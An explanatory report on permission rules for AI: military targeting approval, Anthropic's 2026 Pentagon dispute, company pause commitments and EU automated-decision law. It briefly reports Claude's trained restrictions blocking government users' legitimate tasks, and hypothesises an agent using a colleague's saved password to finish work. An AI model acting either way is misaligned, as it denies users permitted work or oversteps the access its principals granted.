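On the available evidence, the rule requiring human permission was still formally followed in Iran. No public account suggests that Maven launched a missile by itself, and the school had apparently gone through the approval process. But whoever approved the target did not know that it was a school, so the approval was only nominal. The approver may also have had too little time to judge, but nobody outside the military can yet tell. The case shows that a military can have a person approve every target and still destroy a school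 that was visible on public maps. It doesn't prove that AI made human approval nominal, especially since approval had failed in much the same way in Belgrade.

In Ukraine, drone pilots now give permission earlier in an attack. A pilot who marks a particular tank gives real permission, even if the drone then loses contact. If software becomes good enough to find the tank as well, the pilot may approve only an area and a type of target, and jamming will give both armies a strong reason to accept that.

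An international rule that required only a person's approval would do little about either problem. The Minab strike would probably have complied with it.

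## Anthropic's dispute with the US military over autonomous weapons

On 27 February 2026, the day before American forces attacked Iran, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, which was then part of the Maven targeting system. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The limit on autonomous weapons was a kind of permission rule that Anthropic had written into its contract with the military. The military responded by trying to replace Anthropic. Two federal courts, ruling under different statutes, have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it acted lawfully.

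### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded the two disputed uses. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these exclusions at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

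In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Relations worsened when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

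Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump issued his order the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording, writing "I think we are very close here."

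Government lawyers later defended something much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

### Unreliable models and unelected suppliers

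Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. This objection would weaken as models became more reliable.

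Amodei's argument about surveillance would get stronger. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of these records into detailed pictures of people's lives. Amodei complained that the law had not caught up, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule out this kind of surveillance.

The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the demand for all lawful purposes "a simple, common-sense request", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer, whose organisation filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal, argued more carefully in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company can decline the government's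 business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep a veto over lawful operations. In his view, people accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

This is a good argument against letting a supplier supervise operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders proposed something close to that in December 2025, when they suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Permission would then have come from a company executive with no public mandate and probably little knowledge of the battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

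This argument is weaker against fixed limits that both sides know before they sign. The Pentagon could have bought another model, and Amodei offered to help it switch. If the Pentagon really wanted neither of the uses that the limits ruled out, they would hardly have restricted it. The two sides were arguing over who would decide if the Pentagon changed its mind. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

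### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A contract that allows all lawful uses restricts the military only as much as the law does. Beyond the law of war, the main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

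The directive does not require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase never appears in it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises the directive for not making clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate". American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the level depends on the weapon and the situation. They also said that human judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use a weapon, and need not mean manual control of it.

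Suppose a commander sends drones over a strait to sink missile boats, and the drones' software has to distinguish those boats from fishing boats. The commander has studied the traffic in the strait and knows how the drones performed in tests. The decision to send them may then involve an appropriate level of judgment, even though nobody approves each attack. The directive also requires realistic testing, and anyone who authorises the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

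These drones would normally need the senior approvals described earlier, before development and again before fielding, but many defensive weapons are exempt. The exemptions cover supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles, and those that protect drones already deployed (DefenseScoop, 2023). A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either none had met the criteria or the deputy secretary had waived the review for some, so the public cannot judge how strict the process is.

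The table compares the directive with Anthropic's limits, supposing that Claude does the work in each case.

| Use | Anthropic's limits | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets for an officer, who approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed without senior review |
| Choosing and shooting down missiles aimed at a ship, while a sailor watches | Unclear | Allowed without senior review |
| Finding and attacking boats in an area that a commander chose | Forbidden | Allowed after senior review or with a waiver |
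| Breaking into an enemy's network without supervision | Probably allowed | Not covered |
| Compiling purchased data on millions of Americans | Forbidden | Not covered |

It is unclear whether Anthropic's limit applied to the ship's gun, because Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and a sailor who can stop the gun may or may not count as being in the loop. Anthropic's limit was therefore not a strict human-in-the-loop rule either, but it went further than the directive.

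The Senate committee's draft law of June 2026 was still based on the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The important change since 2025 was Hegseth's order on procurement contracts. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" terms now relies on the directive, which the Pentagon can waive or rewrite.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and the other, from 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, saying it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

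On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the ruling as allowing the government to reject a company's terms, but not to use unrelated powers to punish the company for offering them.

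Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Government lawyers repeatedly cited one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

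The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over its models. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training. Both points are right, but government lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon already tests each version before using it. The danger of a hidden restriction justifies testing every supplier's models, but it is a weak reason to exclude one that stated its restrictions openly.

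On free speech, Katsas better explains what started the dispute. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. But the failed talks do not explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop even unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation better explains that instruction.

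Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defence work.

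### What the rivals accepted

Google made a similar refusal in 2018. After thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, it let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge from its principles. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

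In 2026 the military found other suppliers much faster. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly agreed by then to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and in April Google reportedly accepted similar terms for classified work.

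OpenAI also agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept safeguards. Its published terms bar the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons themselves. This limit is more concrete, though a weapon with a data link could still take instructions from a model in the cloud. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was hardly a neutral judge, but he was right that the contract's wording left most of the decision to the Pentagon.

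Some employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

### Whether one company's refusal mattered

The Pentagon still got advanced AI on the terms it wanted after Anthropic refused them, and one company's refusal could rarely prevent that. If four companies could each supply a suitable model and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16. Punishing the first company to refuse makes a second refusal less likely. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

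Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the company model described earlier, customers leave a firm when they discover that it has skipped safety precautions, but here the US military left a firm that insisted on them. Competitive pressure therefore came from the buyer as well as from rival sellers.

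But replacing Claude had drawbacks for the Pentagon. Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon gave itself six months to phase it out. By April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. When a leading supplier refuses, the customer loses whatever advantage that supplier's model has over the next best one, at least until other suppliers catch up.

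It is less clear whether the refusal prevented any autonomous attack. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon had a weapon ready in which Claude would choose targets, or that it has since built one with a rival's model. Autonomous drones generally use much smaller object-recognition programs, which many companies can supply. Anthropic's limit may therefore have covered a use that the Pentagon was not yet close to adopting.

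Anthropic also could not have checked whether the Pentagon was following the limits. Lin described them as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

A rule that bound every supplier would have stopped the Pentagon from switching to a more willing one. A voluntary pact between the existing companies would have been weaker, because the Pentagon could have turned to a newcomer or adapted an open-weight model. Even under a law that covered all suppliers, the companies could not have seen how the military used their models.

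A law that bound the military itself would work better. Any new legal limit would apply under every contract for "all lawful uses" without renegotiation. If Congress required a person to approve each lethal attack, the Pentagon could not escape the requirement by changing suppliers. This would also answer the government's main objection, since elected officials would have made the rule. The Senate committee's draft would not require such approval, because the review process it would write into law permits autonomous weapons.

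Such a law would still not bind China, so Congress would have to decide whether American forces should wait for human approval when Chinese forces might not. The Shenzhen understanding would be little help in that decision because it has no inspections.

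## AI companies' promises to pause if the danger grows

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, it replaced that promise with one to delay a model only in certain situations, which depend on what its rivals are doing. Anthropic explained that a company that stops while others continue may do more harm than good. Governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons make much the same argument.

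### How a safety framework works

A company safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance when a model will need stronger protection. Each **capability threshold** in the framework describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Each threshold has a **required safeguard**, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security that keeps thieves from copying the model. In the strictest frameworks, the company also promises to stop if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

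Suppose a company finds in March that its new model gives real help with a weapon, but its filters won't be ready until June. If it keeps its promise, it withholds the model for three months and perhaps stops training the next one, while its rivals go on selling theirs.

Such a promise resembles a permission rule, except that it governs the company's decision to build or release a model, not each action the model takes. The people who give permission also work for the company that profits from it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

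Anthropic published the first version of this policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for what competitors do, but they are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

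These promises had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it took on the burden of running them as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. However, it also narrowed its security standard that month, so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to its list of revisions. Because companies write these rules themselves, they can adjust them just before they take effect.

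*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they choose most of what it contains.

### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. In 2024 Anthropic restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

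The old promise had an exception. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2026 policy makes this exception much broader. In it, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

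Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, some safeguards for future models might be impossible for any company to put in place alone. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

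The impossible safeguards are a better reason than the unclear tests for making a promise depend on rivals, because unclear tests are a problem for any threshold, including one in a law or treaty. A company that promises to stop until it has one of these safeguards may be promising to stop for good. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It considered this and decided that changing the promise openly was more honest.

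### What now depends on rivals

The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic currently defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
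| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic would therefore pause if it were far ahead, or if all its serious rivals were careful. It has not promised to pause in a close race with even one careless rival. Pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage in such a race, which is also where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that leaders cut safety.

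The condition about careful rivals is hard to meet because it covers all of them. If Anthropic had three rivals, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all three would do so would be only 51 percent. With five rivals, it would be 33 percent. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If any of these companies were about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic would probably have no obligation under this commitment.

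In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on the models it expected to build, not those it already had. The commitment about being in the lead would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that OpenAI and others were not close to building something similar.

Some of Anthropic's duties don't depend on what its rivals do. It must keep its present protections against biological and chemical weapons, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, must both approve. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do without a policy.

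OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their frameworks depend on what competitors do. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says more vaguely that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

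If a rival released an open-weight model that had no filters and helped people make biological weapons, OpenAI could weaken its own filters, but only after a public announcement. Google DeepMind could cite the release as a reason not to adopt a planned safeguard. Anthropic would have to keep its filters but could continue training its next model. Of the three, OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it applies only after a rival has released something. Anthropic can escape its duty to delay merely because it lacks evidence about its rivals.

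### Whether a lone pause makes the world safer

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

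Suppose four companies are about to build dangerous models. Three are careless, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The fourth is careful and has a 2 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one company causes a disaster is 16.0 percent. If the careful company pauses, the risk falls to 14.3 percent, so its pause makes the world slightly safer.

The result can change if the careful company's continued work makes its rivals safer. If its research and example lower each rival's risk from 5 percent to 4 percent, the total is 13.3 percent when it continues, so pausing would be worse. If they lower each rival's risk only to 4.5 percent, the total is 14.6 percent, and pausing would be slightly better. The break-even point is about 4.4 percent. Continuing is therefore safer only if the company, besides being more careful than its rivals, also makes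 them safer and would lose much of that influence by pausing.

This could be true of Anthropic, whose policy OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly imitated. But no one can measure such an effect to within half a percentage point, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to choose the higher estimate. Rivals might also slow down a little if the leader paused, as they do in Gan's model, and that would strengthen the case for pausing.

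Any leading company can make the same argument. If each of the four believes it is the careful one, all of them continue and blame one another. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, a newsletter from a San Francisco nonprofit, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which then encourages companies to loosen them further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

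One Anthropic board member defended the change as an alternative to tying the company to the mast. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to be released. Similarly, a promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, but that is also when a promise that depends on rivals is most likely to lapse.

Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would reduce the danger only a little. But its old promise could still have helped, because it gave rivals and governments some reason to expect that Anthropic would stop. In an assurance game, that expectation can persuade others to hold back too. A promise to stop only if others have already shown restraint gives them less reason to hold back first.

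### The statement against Anthropic

Critics raised this change again on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges", lobbied for self-serving regulation, and "is not a safe AI company". It also accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff.

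More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Anthropic's public offering raised over $81 billion. The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The founders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement. They could hardly have agreed on a remedy, and the statement does not ask Anthropic to restore its promise or governments to pass a law.

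Anthropic had faced a similar accusation in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy.

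The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledge, but "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation of the changes. Anthropic's reply doesn't really answer the main charge, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still be building something that nobody can yet make safe.

### Microsoft's code for its own models

Microsoft instead published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's report *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

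Suppose an agent has to reconcile a company's accounts by Friday but lacks permission to open the payroll file. Microsoft's code would require it to stop and report that it could not finish. A less restricted agent might find a colleague's saved password and deliver the accounts on time. Some customers would prefer the second agent, at least until a similar one leaked their salary data.

Microsoft may find this code easier to keep than a promise to pause. Much of the harm from a disobedient agent falls on the customer who uses it, so customers have a reason to pay for obedience. They have less reason to pay for a pause, whose benefits everyone shares. The code also allows Microsoft to keep building more capable models, and it doesn't cover the other companies' models that Microsoft sells access to.

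Microsoft can still weaken the code if it loses too many customers. A model can also break a rule that its developer trained it to follow, so the code would only show how Microsoft wants its models to behave.

### Which binding rules companies support

A company that can't pause because of competition should welcome a law that makes its rivals pause too, and the leading companies publicly do. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. OpenAI also called for a global slowdown. Both companies released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). In July, Amodei and OpenAI's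 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter asking for control over the pace of AI development.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still race until there is one. But a company also gives up nothing by supporting a global agreement while none is close, so what it asks for in an actual bill is better evidence of its sincerity.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.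 Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

The bill would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, which reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's own policy. In February, Anthropic recommended that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that those models are safe, and that third parties with authority over all leading developers decide whether the argument is adequate. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic says it is for biological weapons. If nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous, the developer could sell it under the bill but would have to wait under the February recommendations.

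Anthropic may have chosen weaker terms because it thought Congress would reject stronger ones. Courts also protect companies from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic had good reason to fear after how the Pentagon had treated it. In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Requiring the government to show a court that a catastrophe is imminent might make such orders harder to issue, whether or not they were justified.

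Critics accuse Anthropic of opposite faults. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, says the company uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow (Fortune, 2026). The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic has lobbied to weaken safety bills. The leaked draft fits the second charge better, since it would place few obstacles in front of a smaller rival. The draft suggests that Anthropic will accept a law that also covers its competitors, but resists letting a regulator withhold permission until a developer has shown that its model is safe.

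## European law on automated decisions, and why it arrives late

Companies and armies can drop the permission rules they set for themselves, but the European Union has put some permission rules into law. Since 2018, it has restricted decisions about people that a computer makes alone. A second set of rules, on human oversight of high-risk AI, was due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment that delayed the start until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

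### The right to a human decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of an online lender that refuses credit automatically and an employer that recruits without human involvement. The idea is older than modern AI. France had a similar rule in 1978, and the EU adopted one in 1995.

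Under Article 22's three exceptions, a company may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision, put their case and have a human intervene.

Suppose a lender's program rejects a student's loan application without human involvement. If no exception applies, the lender has broken the law, because a person should have taken part in the decision. If the contract exception applies, the rejection takes effect immediately, and a person reviews it only if the student asks. The exceptions therefore replace a requirement for human permission with a right to appeal afterward.

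### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

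The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The score met all three conditions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low, so producing the score was itself the decision. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

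As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about banks' refusals. If bank staff often lent to people with low scores, the same score might be only advice. By this reasoning, an officer who approved almost every target a program proposed would not really be deciding either, although the GDPR does not apply to military operations.

### Real review and rubber stamps

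In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities warned that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a human. The review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as fully automated.

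An appeals court in Amsterdam applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeals court found the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

These tests need evidence from inside the company. Reviewers who accept 98 percent of a system's recommendations may be careless, or the system may be right 98 percent of the time. To tell the difference, a regulator has to find out what the reviewers saw, how long they spent, and whether they could disagree without getting into trouble.

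### A treaty waiting for ratifications and a looser British rule

Convention 108+ would extend a similar right beyond the EU. It updates a 1981 data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It says nobody should be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone has considered their views. States have been able to sign it since October 2018, but it needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had a little over 30 in 2025.

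The UK has loosened its rule. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with a general permission, except for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A company must still tell people about the decision and give them a human review if they ask. The student refused at midnight could still appeal to a person, but would usually have no right to have a person involved beforehand. The act also adopts part of the regulators' test by treating a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

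British ministers presented the act as a way to support economic growth. But they could loosen the rules only so far, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to the UK only while it considers British protection essentially equivalent to its own. The EU renewed that judgment in December 2025, despite the new act. A month earlier, the European Commission had itself proposed making Article 22's contract exception easier to use. Access to a large market can help keep a rule in place, though here the EU tolerated a substantial change.

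### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe also produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). They must assess and reduce risks, provide oversight suited to the context, and give people whose rights an AI system violates a way to complain. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But the treaty doesn't require a person to approve anything an AI system does.

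The convention also leaves out the cases where rivals find restraint hardest. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, the UK and Japan, but not China, Russia or India. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. If all four arrived in January 2027,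 the convention would take effect on 1 May.

The EU was the first to accept the convention. When it ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act. A month later, the European Parliament voted to postpone the act's main rules for high-risk systems, which delayed much of what the EU had promised to do under the convention.

### What Article 14 requires

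Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and migration, or AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems used only for military or national security purposes are exempt.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, keeps the requirements of the 2021 draft described earlier. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can, as appropriate, understand and monitor them, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

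Most of this describes a human on the loop. A hiring program could reject 300 applicants overnight without breaking Article 14, as long as a trained recruiter could monitor it, stop it and reverse its rejections. Article 22 of the GDPR would be the bigger obstacle, because it concerns whether a person took part in each decision. It can require the meaningful review that Article 14 makes possible.

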